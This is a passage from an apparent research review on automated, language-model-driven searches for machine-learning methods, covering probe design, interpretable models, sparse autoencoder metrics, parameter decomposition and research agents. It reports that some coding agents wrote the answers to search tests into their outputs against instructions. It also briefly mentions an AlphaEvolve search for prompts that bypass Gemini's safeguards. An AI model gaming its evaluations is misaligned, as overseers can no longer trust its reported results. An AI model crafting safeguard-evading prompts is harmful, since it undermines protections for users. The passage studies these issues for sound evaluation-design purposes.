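| AlphaEvolve, final | 4.8 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 2.53 |
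| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

Both evolved probes use a form of MultiMax. The early one is a MultiMax probe with an extra layer that combines its outputs, and the final one adds complicated gating and regularization. The final probe beat the attention probe in more than 96% of resampled comparisons. It did about as well as the researchers' best hand-designed probe, the rolling attention probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and returns the highest average.

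The final probe did worse than its starting point on known jailbreaks and harmless long prompts, which the search score left out. But it missed only 27.6% of a newer set of disguised attacks, compared with 43.4% for the attention probe. It matched the attention probe on ordinary classification datasets with short texts and another language model, Gemma 2, so its advantage seems to be specific to the shift from short prompts to long ones.

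Kramár and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in validation error early in the search to "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the metric. The gain on the test prompts was smaller than the validation curve suggested. They reduced the noise by training several seeds for each candidate. They recommend starting with a short search, checking its results against metrics it does not optimize, and fixing the evaluation before starting a longer search.

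That advice also comes from a second search, in which AlphaEvolve looked for prompts that get past Gemini's safeguards. Some candidates made the prompts so long that the servers crashed, and the evaluation counted the missing response as a success. The researchers fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

### Optimizing readability itself

Chanin's search relied on known features and the probe search on labelled prompts. Neither scored whether anyone could understand the result. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, tried to score this for models that predict a quantity from a table of data. They wanted models that a language model could understand by reading a printed description.

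The test fits a candidate model to artificial data, prints the result as text and gives only this text to GPT-4o, which has to answer a question. For example, the text might contain the equation

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question might ask for the prediction at x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The right answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given output. The interpretability score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly.

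Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests and randomly chose 43 of them to guide the search. The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, rewrote a single Python file, trying to improve both the score on these 43 tests and prediction accuracy on 65 datasets. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

The evolved models combined accuracy and readability better than 16 established methods on the 157 tests that the search had not used. In the table, accuracy ranks range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

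| Model | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed, % |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a large neural network | 0.16 | 17 |
| HingeEBM, evolved | 0.19 | 71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, evolved | 0.36 | 80 |
| Linear regression | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69 |

Singh and colleagues rechecked one run on 16 new datasets and found similar results. They then gave ten of the evolved models to four data-analysis agents, which answered research questions about 13 datasets. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with an expert analysis. Average scores rose by 73% for the weakest agent and 8% for the strongest. Prompts that recommended one of two established packages of interpretable models changed the scores by less than 4%, so the recommendation alone does not explain the gains.

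Some agents cheated by writing the answers to the 43 search tests directly into the printed description, even though their instructions prohibited it. Singh and colleagues identified the resulting models by their much lower scores on the held-out tests. The problem was most common in the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort. Singh and colleagues suggest keeping the test questions behind an interface so that the agent never sees them.

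The held-out tests are less useful when agents optimize a model's printed description separately from the model itself, as they did in eight of the ten selected models. HingeEBM, for instance, predicts with a set of bent lines but prints a single slope for each input. This short description is usually accurate enough to answer the questions, but it does not fully describe how the model makes its predictions. HingeEBM's interpretability score therefore depends on a simplified description, while its accuracy score measures the full model.

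GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar scores when they replaced GPT-4o as the reader (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85). Singh and colleagues did not test human readers and acknowledge that a description that suits a language model may not suit a person.

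## What score a search for decompositions could use

Researchers can judge a preference loss by the model it trains. A decomposition lists a network's parts without changing the network, and researchers have no agreed way to score whether the list is right. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues objected that most earlier work measured progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with proxies of unclear practical relevance. When they released the benchmark, they admitted that they did not know how to measure how good an SAE is. Several partial scores exist, but a search would exploit whichever one it was given, so researchers need to know how much each score can rise without a better explanation of the network.

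### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

The usual score measures how closely reconstructions match the original activation vectors at a fixed average number of active latents. It is also the most precise score: in Chanin's audit of SAEBench, squared reconstruction error separated sparse autoencoders more clearly than any other metric. Using this score means assuming that if a few parts at a time can reconstruct the activations, those are the parts the network uses.

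A small example shows how that can fail. Suppose features A and B occur together on 80% of inputs and separately on 10% each, always with a magnitude of 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs every input exactly, with 1.8 latents active on average. Adding a third latent for "A and B together" cuts the average to 1 and keeps the reconstruction exact. This improves the score a lot, even though the network has no third feature. Similarly, the matching-pursuit SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested improved reconstruction without learning the true features any better.

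### The SAEBench tasks

SAEBench adds tests of whether latents match concepts that people can name:

- Sparse probing finds the few latents that best predict a label, such as the profession described in a biography, and trains a small classifier on them. A newer variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.
- SCR trains a classifier on data in which two properties always occur together, such as profession and gender. It then switches off the latents tied to the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.
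- TPP switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than related ones.
- Autointerp has one language model describe a latent from examples. A second language model then uses the description to predict when the latent will be active.
- RAVEL tries to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language.

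Chanin ran each test five times on the same published SAE, changing only the test's random seed. He also made two damaged versions of a smaller SAE from the same layer of Google's Gemma 2. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that latents wrote the wrong directions. The other had random weights and about as many active latents as the original. In the table, the first column of numbers shows the smallest statistically reliable gap between two single scores.

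| Test | Smallest reliable gap | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.012 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

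The first three tests don't use the decoder, and they include sae-probes, which Chanin considers the most reliable of the set. A candidate could therefore raise its score on them with latents that predict labels well but have meaningless decoder directions. Autointerp probably also gives higher scores to latents that detect a single word, because they are easy to describe.

Scores on the other three tests do change when the decoder is shuffled, although TPP's drop of 0.042 barely exceeds its margin of error. To check whether SAEs that learn the right features score higher, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, where the features are known, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Sparse probing scores correlated fairly well with MCC, which measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. The rank correlation was at least 0.82 with 16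 latents and labels that combined two or three features, as long as the SAE could cover at least some of those features. TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 with ten latents. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents switched off and −0.64 with 500.

Even with ten latents, SCR also scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin assembled from the true features. A search guided by SCR could therefore replace the correct decomposition with a worse one that scores higher. Sparse probing scores can saturate near the maximum, which hides differences between SAEs. On single features with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

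The tests also agree less when the SAEs being compared are similar, and a search mostly has to choose between small variants. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the rankings from different metrics had a correlation of 0.44. For four variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08.

### Random features and different seeds

Chanin cites a more damaging result by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who reported that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on autointerp, sparse probing and causal editing. But in Chanin's own table, the random SAE does clearly worse than the intact one. Chanin randomized all the SAE's weights, while Korznikov and colleagues may have randomized only some. Either way, a search needs a random baseline within its own template. On sae-probes, for example, a score of 0.881 is only 0.136 above what random weights achieve.

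He also cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. This counts against the view that an SAE lists the network's own parts. The other 70% are not necessarily wrong, though, because an SAE too small to hold all of a network's features might learn a different selection each time.

Researchers could score a decomposition method by how closely its results agree across random seeds, and Song and colleagues have proposed such a measure. Agreement alone is very easy to achieve, because a method that always returned the individual neurons would score perfectly, and neurons are the units that dictionary learning was meant to replace.

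### Features as atomic units

Two proposals from October 2026 try to define a good set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every representation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M. They prove that any other dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least K directions for some inputs, and at least 2K for some inputs if it has fewer than M directions in total.

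The proof requires the amounts of the features to vary freely. In the example with A and B, the combined latent could represent the pair because both amounts were always 1. If the amounts vary independently, one latent cannot represent both.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, with suitable sparsity, a dictionary that is too small should learn the most common features first. Those features should reappear in larger SAEs and in SAEs trained on other texts. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared fraction was usually zero and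 never above 15%.

These figures suggest scoring a candidate by the share of its features that persist when the dictionary size or the training text changes. This score would penalize the combined latent, which is useless on texts where A and B rarely occur together. But a candidate could score well by learning only very common features. The score also assumes that a sparse sum of directions is the right form for a decomposition, and it cannot show that the network computes anything with those directions.

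Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the purpose of features, which is to help people explain what a model does. Ideally, each concept has exactly one feature and each feature stands for exactly one concept. This rules out duplicates, missing concepts, features that mix several concepts and features that are never active. Few features should also be active at once, because an explanation with a thousand terms is too long to follow.

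Their main practical change concerns averaging. Tests such as autointerp usually give every latent the same weight, however much it contributes. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of latent i on an input as

|zᵢ| / Σⱼ |zⱼ|

which is its share of the total activation. In the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active latents had a median share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs over 30%. Suppose ten latents out of 10,000 score 0.5 for interpretability and the rest score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90. If the ten carry 30% of the activation, the weighted average is 0.78. Zhang and Wang report that dominant latents really are less interpretable than others, and more redundant.

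They also found that sparser SAEs tend to be more dominated by a few latents. This held in 17 of 18 groups of SAEs for the small model GPT-2. Pressure for sparsity may work partly by suppressing weak latents, without splitting strong ones into finer concepts.

A search might exploit the fact that dominance depends on how a latent is scaled. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its direction lowers its dominance without changing the reconstruction, so the template would have to fix the directions' lengths. A larger difficulty is that nobody has the list of concepts for a real language model, so a language-model judge has to stand in for it, at a level of detail that the researchers choose. Zhang and Wang present their conditions as necessary and do not claim that meeting them guarantees a correct causal account.

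### Planted features and known mechanisms

SynthSAEBench needs no judge because its creators built known features into a synthetic model. The benchmark assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, which is true of that model by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test because a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence, because a candidate can adapt to the statistics of one synthetic model, as Chanin suspects Claude's design did.

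The benchmark cannot score a method that returns pieces of weights, for the simple reason that it contains no network. Its activations come straight from the planted features. Adding a network would not solve the problem. Take the identity matrix from the toy model with three features, where two rank-one pieces at right angles are the right answer and three pieces along the feature directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the wrong one. MCC ranks these answers as follows:

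| Decomposition of the identity matrix | MCC | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Three pieces along w₁, w₂ and w₃ | 1.00 | no |
| Two pieces along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.93 | yes |
| The same two pieces, both turned by 45° | 0.97 | yes |

The wrong decomposition gets the maximum score, and two equally good ones get different scores. The score does work for the matrix W in the same model, where the correct decomposition has exactly one piece per feature, but it fails where the steps of a computation don't correspond one to one with the features.

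Small networks with known mechanisms can fill part of this gap. The toy models for APD and SPD have known correct decompositions of their weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention an earlier study in which parameter decomposition identified induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, in a transformer trained on a toy task. For SAEs, Chanin lists tests based on board positions in chess and Othello. A network with both planted features and planted mechanisms could be used to score both families of methods, each against its own correct answer.

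Such scores are reliable only if people have worked out the mechanism correctly and larger networks resemble the small ones. A search could easily overfit to a few toy networks, much as VAD-CFR overfitted to four games.

### Description length

Description length looks like a natural common scale, because any decomposition can be written down in bits. The best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting the explanation itself. The extra latent in the example with A and B would add to the total. The lookup table that VPD's masks are designed to exclude would also score poorly. With a million training examples, naming the right component takes only 20 bits, but the message must also include the table, which is enormous.

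The hard part is deciding what the message describes. An SAE gives a short description of activations, and VPD gives one of the weights that matter on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues regard both as stand-ins for a short description of the computation. To rank the two methods on one scale, researchers would have to make both describe the same thing. The obvious choice is the network's output on a given set of inputs.

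By VPD's published figures, naming the roughly 205 important subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits at each position in a text, or seven per subcomponent. Running the model on those subcomponents alone loses only 0.33 bits per token in accuracy. Using no subcomponents and guessing evenly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would lose only about 11.7 bits. The total message is therefore shortest when it names no subcomponents, and a search that minimized its length would discard the explanation.

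One solution is to describe the whole list of output probabilities instead of one token, which gives accuracy more weight. But then someone has to choose how precisely to state the probabilities. A simpler solution is to compare methods at equal output loss, which avoids having to weigh bits against accuracy.

A score also needs a way to count parts of different sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues used three counts in their comparison with transcoders: the active parts per module, that count adjusted for the number of parts each method needs to rebuild a feed-forward layer, and the parameters in the active parts. The parameter count comes closest to a common unit. In their model, an ordinary transcoder latent has 1,536 parameters, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A VPD subcomponent of a feed-forward matrix has 3,840, so it counts as 2.5 ordinary latents. A cross-layer latent that writes to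 all four layers also has 3,840.

By this measure, the full VPD dictionary is long. Its 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, while the original matrices contain 28 million. The description is much shorter for individual inputs, where the 205 important subcomponents contain only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the matrices.

Parameter counts also leave out how the parts interact. VPD keeps the network's own nonlinear functions, whereas a transcoder replaces them. A fair conversion would account for the functions a reader has to understand in each method, but nobody has settled on how much weight to give them.

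### Removing and editing parts

Causal tests change a part of the network and check whether it then behaves as the decomposition implies. This relies on removal of a part having a clear meaning, but the effect can depend heavily on which other parts are active. For example, given the text "< u , v", Bushnaq and colleagues' model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output subcomponents of the second attention layer at the last position from the full model lowers this to 0.015. In a version with only the subcomponents selected for this prediction, the same removal leaves the probability close to 1.

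VPD's adversary deals with this by searching for the most damaging combination of unimportant parts to remove. A candidate that marks every part as important could pass because the adversary would have nothing to remove, so the test needs a limit on the number of important parts. A candidate might also pass because its damaging combinations are hard to find by gradient ascent. Bushnaq and colleagues call their attack relatively primitive.

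This test cannot rank SAEs against weight components as it stands. Every SAE passes, because an inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction and removing it has no effect. An unimportant subcomponent is still part of the weights, so removing it may well have some effect.

A shared test would have to measure how much each kind of removal changes the network's output. To remove a latent, the experimenter would subtract zᵢdᵢ from the activations and leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. To remove a weight component, the experimenter would subtract it from the weights at the same positions in the text. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs would measure both effects on one scale.

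However, a large effect does not show that the part is a good one, since removing an entire layer has one too. Researchers would also have to specify an intended change, such as making the model place a city in a different country, and compare the side effects of edits that achieve it equally well.

The emoticon edit by Bushnaq and colleagues was a test of this kind, and fine-tuning on 947 examples did better than the manual edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples still had smaller side effects than the manual edit within 20 tokens, though not in the rest of the data. Fine-tuning explains nothing about the network, so a candidate could also score well on editing without explaining anything. Editing is a useful check on a decomposition, but a search that relied on it alone might just find a better way to fine-tune.

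### What the scores cost

A search also needs a score that is quick enough to compute many times. At 20 minutes per training run, a search over 100 candidates would need about 33 GPU-hours on SynthSAEBench. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gives a cost of over $1,000 per change for language models. At that price, the same search would cost more than $100,000, and the tests still might not distinguish the candidates.

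A comparable figure for a parameter decomposition is harder to find, but the training method should take a lot of compute. An SAE can train on stored activations without running the network again. VPD runs the whole network on each batch once intact, again with random masks, and several more times while the adversary improves its own masks. The 38,912 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues released together contain between 60 and 149 million numbers, roughly two to five times as many as the matrices they decompose. Another network has to learn which subcomponents matter on each input.

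Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model on a narrow subset of its data might take much less compute. A search over whole methods would probably have to start with the toy networks, since only they require little enough compute, and their correct decompositions are also known. The few best methods could then be tested on the four-layer language model.

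## Whether such search can find more than variants

Language-model searches have produced new losses, training algorithms and encoders, but no new way of decomposing a network. This is weak evidence about what they could produce, because hardly anyone has asked for one. Chanin and the commenter who ran a similar experiment both gave their agents a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and asked for a higher score, so a better SAE was the most they could expect. But there is a more general argument that such searches can find only variants, and assessing it requires knowing what counts as more than a variant.

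### Four grades of novelty

A candidate can depart from existing methods to four degrees:

- A changed setting gives existing code a different number or option, such as a smaller batch size.
- A variant puts new code into one slot of an existing template. TopK and JumpReLU are variants of the original SAE, because they select latents differently but still return directions.
- A recombination joins published mechanisms that do different jobs, perhaps from different fields.
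- A new kind of method changes what researchers decompose or what they count as a part. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) did both, because its parts are sets of weights instead of directions in activation space.

For a loss or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the top grade would mean a kind of learning signal that nobody had used before, since neither decomposes anything.

| Candidate | Grade | Reason | Possible objection |
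|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | variant | puts a new curve into the slot f(βρ) | the curve joins two known losses |
| Annealed Q-blending | variant | replaces soft actor-critic's rule for combining its two critics | with one more coefficient in the original code, it would be a changed setting |
| CG-FPD | recombination | joins a learned model of the environment, planning by sampling and imitation of the planner | the combination may be unusual enough to count as new |
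| DF-CWP-CP | recombination | joins a learned model, confidence weights and averaged copies of the policy | it uses the averaged copies in an unfamiliar way |
| LISTA encoder | recombination | adds a correction step from a 2010 algorithm to a BatchTopK encoder | its parts are still directions, so the result is a variant |

The objections to DiscoPOP and the LISTA encoder arise because "recombination" describes where a candidate came from, while the other grades describe what it changes. DiscoPOP joins two curves that are alternative choices for the same loss function, so it seems closer to a variant. The LISTA step does something the SAE's encoder didn't do before, but a reader who considers only the finished dictionary could reasonably grade it lower.

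DF-CWP-CP has the best claim to a new mechanism. It keeps a fast and a slow moving average of the policy, and the loss rises when the policy's action changes from one moment to the next in a different direction from the averaged policies' actions. Sygkounas and colleagues point out that averaged copies usually supply stable targets for predictions, whereas here they supply a reference for how the action changes. They didn't test the algorithm without this penalty, so the penalty may contribute nothing. None of the five candidates clearly reaches the top grade.

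### The argument for "only variants"

The argument has three premises:

1. A candidate can only fill the slots in its template, so it inherits the template's idea of a part.
2. The search score measures one kind of part, so a candidate with another kind gets a low score or none.
3. Language models mostly recombine what they have read, so they would rarely propose another kind of part even if the template and the score allowed it.

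A narrow template or a narrow score would be enough to rule out finding a new kind of method, while the habit of recombining only makes finding one unlikely. In an earlier search, the template prevented GPT-4 from dividing by the length of an answer because its functions never received the length. SynthSAEBench's score is also too narrow for some methods, since it cannot evaluate pieces of weights without a network.

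Sygkounas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the third. When their prompts ruled out the standard mechanisms, GPT-5.2 used other published ones, such as planning with a learned model. In discussing limitations, the researchers describe the winning algorithms as new recombinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new update rules, and they attribute this to both the search space and the language model.

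But their prompts also called for recombination. Crossover merges two parents by design, and even the mutation prompt, which required the result to differ from all known algorithms, suggested combining principles from several paradigms. Selection may also have contributed, because a strange new mechanism that worked poorly at first would have scored below its island's average and been eliminated. The published analysis of the two winners doesn't show how many stranger ideas the model proposed.

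### APD as a program

A wider template is the obvious answer to the first premise. APD makes a good example because it is a new kind of method and its loss fits into a few lines:

```
def apd_loss(theta, f, x, P):
    faithful = mean((theta - sum(P))**2)

    y = f(x, theta)                       # run the original network
    scores = [influence(y, theta, p) for p in P]
    active = top_k(P, scores)
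    minimal = D(y, f(x, sum(active)))     # run it with the active parts only

    simple = sum(s**0.5 for p in active for s in singular_values(p))
    return faithful + b1*minimal + b2*simple
```

Here `theta` holds the weights of the trained network, `f` runs the network on an input `x` with the weights it is given, and `P` is the list of components, the only thing that training changes. `influence` computes a component's attribution. In Braun and colleagues' method, each training step takes two forward passes, one backward pass per output to compute the influences, and one more backward pass to update the components. In some experiments they also make the hidden activations of the two forward passes similar, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right outputs by a different computation.

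Whether a search could write this program depends on what the template passes to it.

| What the candidate receives | What it can express |
|---|---|
| Activations at one layer | every SAE design, but not APD |
| Activations before and after a layer | transcoders as well, but not APD |
| The weights, with no way to run the network | the faithfulness loss and a penalty on rank, but not the minimality loss |
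| The weights, data and a function that runs the network with any weights | all of APD |

The first row is easy to prove. Doubling all the weights after the chosen layer leaves the activations at that layer unchanged, so a candidate given only those activations returns the same parts as before. If those parts added up to the old weights, they cannot add up to the new ones. The second row is less absolute, because a candidate could estimate a single weight matrix from enough examples of its inputs and outputs, but it would still need a way to run the rest of the network.

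A template that lets candidates change only the loss function is also too narrow for APD's successors. SPD needs a second network to predict importance, and VPD needs an adversary as well. To cover them, a template would have to let each candidate include a whole training procedure with its own auxiliary networks. The template that Sygkounas and colleagues used for reinforcement learning already allowed this, so it is feasible, but more candidates crash.

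A wide template can also reveal the answer. If the template requires a list of components shaped like the network's weights, the experimenters have already redefined what counts as a part, and the search can find only variants of parameter decomposition. A less revealing template would require a list of parts of any kind and a function `run(x, keep)` that returns the network's output when only the parts in `keep` are active. For an SAE, this function would rebuild the activations from the chosen latents and run the remaining layers. For APD, it would add up the chosen components and run the network with the resulting weights.

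### Whether a neutral score would be enough

The same function helps with the second premise, because it allows one score for different kinds of parts. In the toy network that computes 100 separate functions with 50 neurons, for example, the evaluator could search for a small group of parts for each function whose removal changes that function's output and leaves the other 99 unchanged. This test works whether the parts are directions or weights.

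Such a score would still depend on what the person who builds the toy network counts as one mechanism, and a different choice could favour a different kind of part. The score would also need a limit on the number and size of the parts.

Even a perfectly neutral score would only stop the search from rejecting a new kind of method that already works. It wouldn't help the search find one, because the first version of a new method often performs worse than a well-tuned old one. APD, for instance, was brittle even on the smallest toy model. A search that kept only its highest-scoring programs could easily have replaced APD with an SAE with a slightly better encoder.

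AlphaEvolve's database offers a partial remedy, since it borrows the idea of keeping the best program of each distinct type. For decompositions, the type could depend on whether a program reads activations, weights or both, which a computer can record, and the search could rank each type separately. Weight-based programs would then compete only with one another until they had improved. A neutral score therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, because the selection rule also needs to change.

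### How SAEs and APD came about

The third premise may well be true, but it supports the conclusion only if recombination never leads to a new kind of part, and the history of the field suggests that it sometimes does. SAEs descend from sparse coding, which described images and other sensory data as sums of a few learned patterns. Researchers applied most of the same mathematics to the activations of a network. That changed what they decomposed, which is enough for the top grade.

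APD has a similar history. Lee Sharkey, one of its inventors, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the method joined two lines of thought. He had worked on SAEs for some time and had noticed conceptual and practical problems with them, while his colleague Lucius Bushnaq had been thinking about a possible theoretical foundation for decomposing networks. When Filan suggested that APD was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself, Sharkey agreed that there were many parallels, though he didn't want to overstate them. Both methods are meant to use as few pieces as possible, APD to describe the network's computation and an SAE to describe the results of that computation.

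Many of APD's ingredients had also appeared before. Braun and colleagues took the idea of selecting the k most important components from the BatchTopK SAE, and they cite work from 1988 among the sources for estimating importance with gradients. So APD is a new kind of method that came from recombining earlier ideas. Nearly any method looks like a recombination in hindsight, so the objection that language models only recombine is much weaker than it sounds.

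Sharkey's account raises a different difficulty for automated search. His group changed direction because its members had come to think that SAEs were the wrong tool, a conclusion they did not draw from a benchmark score. If a search starts with SAEs and its score rises, there is no comparable reason for it to abandon them.

### Ideas a model could write and ideas it is likely to write

A template may allow programs that the language model rarely proposes. If the model proposes splitting the weights in one of every 1,000 candidates, a search over 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one such proposal. At a rate of one in 100, the chance would be 63%. In either case, the proposal would also have to work well enough for the search to keep it.

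Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, measured this kind of likelihood for research ideas in general. They took 16,068 papers about language models and had a language model extract short statements of each paper's methods. By grouping similar statements, they obtained 273 recurring ideas, which they call atoms. A research direction is then a set of three atoms. They trained two small models to score each set:

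- Coherence is high if the atoms could plausibly appear together in one paper.
- Availability is high if several existing authors have published work that puts them in a position to combine those atoms.

With z_C for coherence and z_U for unavailability, both rescaled to a common range, the ranking score is

F = (1 − β) z_C + β z_U

Suppose one combination has z_C = 2 and z_U = −1, and another has 1 for both. With β = 0, the first, more familiar combination scores 2 and the second scores 1. With β = 0.7, the value Artiles and colleagues used, the first scores −0.1 and the second still scores 1, so the second ranks higher.

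They compared the 300 highest-ranked combinations with 300 that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same list of atoms. The table gives the effective number of distinct ideas, which is lower when many ideas share atoms, and the proportion of ideas that had at least two atoms in common with another idea.

| Source of the 300 ideas | Effective number of ideas | With a near-duplicate, % |
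|---|---|---|
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 | 96.3 |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 | 94.0 |
| Claude, one long request | 197.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini, one long request | 182.7 | 94.0 |
| Ranking by F | 225.2 | 51.3 |
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8.0 |

The language models' ideas clustered around sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and interpretability, which is a particular problem for a search that would have to move away from SAEs. Artiles and colleagues then had an automated system develop ten ideas from each source into research reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas centred on interpretability, but eight of the resulting reports did. None of the ideas ranked by F drifted in this way. Ten ideas per source are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, but the drift suggests that an unusual idea can turn into a familiar one during development.

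The table also shows a simple remedy. The effective number more than tripled when Claude wrote all 300 ideas in one request and so could see its earlier ones. Chanin found the opposite, as seeing its earlier reports made Claude stick to its first successes. This may be because Chanin's agent saw which ideas had worked and was trying to raise a score.

To test whether their scores could predict later research, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and ranked all 1.14 million possible combinations. With β = 0, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as a random selection would. But 733 of those 762 had already appeared in older papers. The top 10,000 included 29 of the 1,411 combinations that first appeared in 2025. Raising β to 0.4 increased this to 40, about three times as many as expected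 by chance.

That is one strictly new combination for every 250 guesses, and an automated search could test that many if each test took only minutes. But a match is weak evidence that the guess would have led to a later paper's idea, because it only requires that the paper contain the same three atoms. The method also cannot invent atoms. Because an atom has to recur across papers, an idea that only one group has ever used would probably not be on the list. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to the language models in the comparison because they had to choose from the same 273 atoms.

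### Research agents with a fixed score

Most of the searches described so far used language models to write short pieces of code. Newer research agents read papers, plan experiments and run them for days, so they might be more likely to find a new kind of method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor.

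A later Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), looked more closely at the methods themselves. The researchers asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. They surveyed the literature, wrote a short paper about each proposed method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and saw the model's scores on several benchmarks. All ten top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

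Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150.

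The winning methods were mostly familiar. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% followed the same 2023 approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, usually DPO. The best method against deception, Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, used the ordinary loss for predicting the next word without modification. Its data was unusual in containing pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true.

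Three language models rated how surprising each idea was on a scale from 1 to 100, where 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques and only scores above 80 mean a new mechanism. Human ideas averaged 42, the agents' typical ideas 33 and the agents' seven winning ideas 36.

Chen and colleagues then repeated two of the searches with a filter that let the agents test only ideas rated above 60 for surprise. On sycophancy, the best method found with the filter closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% without it. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% of the gap with or without the filter. In longer simulated conversations, the method found with the filter was much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy. They ran only one filtered search per problem, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

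The winners' surprise ratings rose to 64 and 66, an increase that the filter practically guaranteed. Both ratings fall in the range for non-obvious syntheses, which roughly corresponds to recombination. The experiment still shows that an instruction during selection can push agents away from their default ideas without an obvious loss in score. A search for decompositions could use a similar filter, such as one that rejects every candidate whose parts are directions in activation space.

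### Research agents without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a fixed score. It took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, and access to processors for experiments. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

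The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents gave up on those hypotheses too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. When language-model reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started again with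 a different approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.

A second run on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, also produced no new method. The agent used up its budget after about two days.

Two questions are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues list other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Several members of the core team also disclose, as a possible bias, that they are publicly sceptical that AI research will soon accelerate itself.

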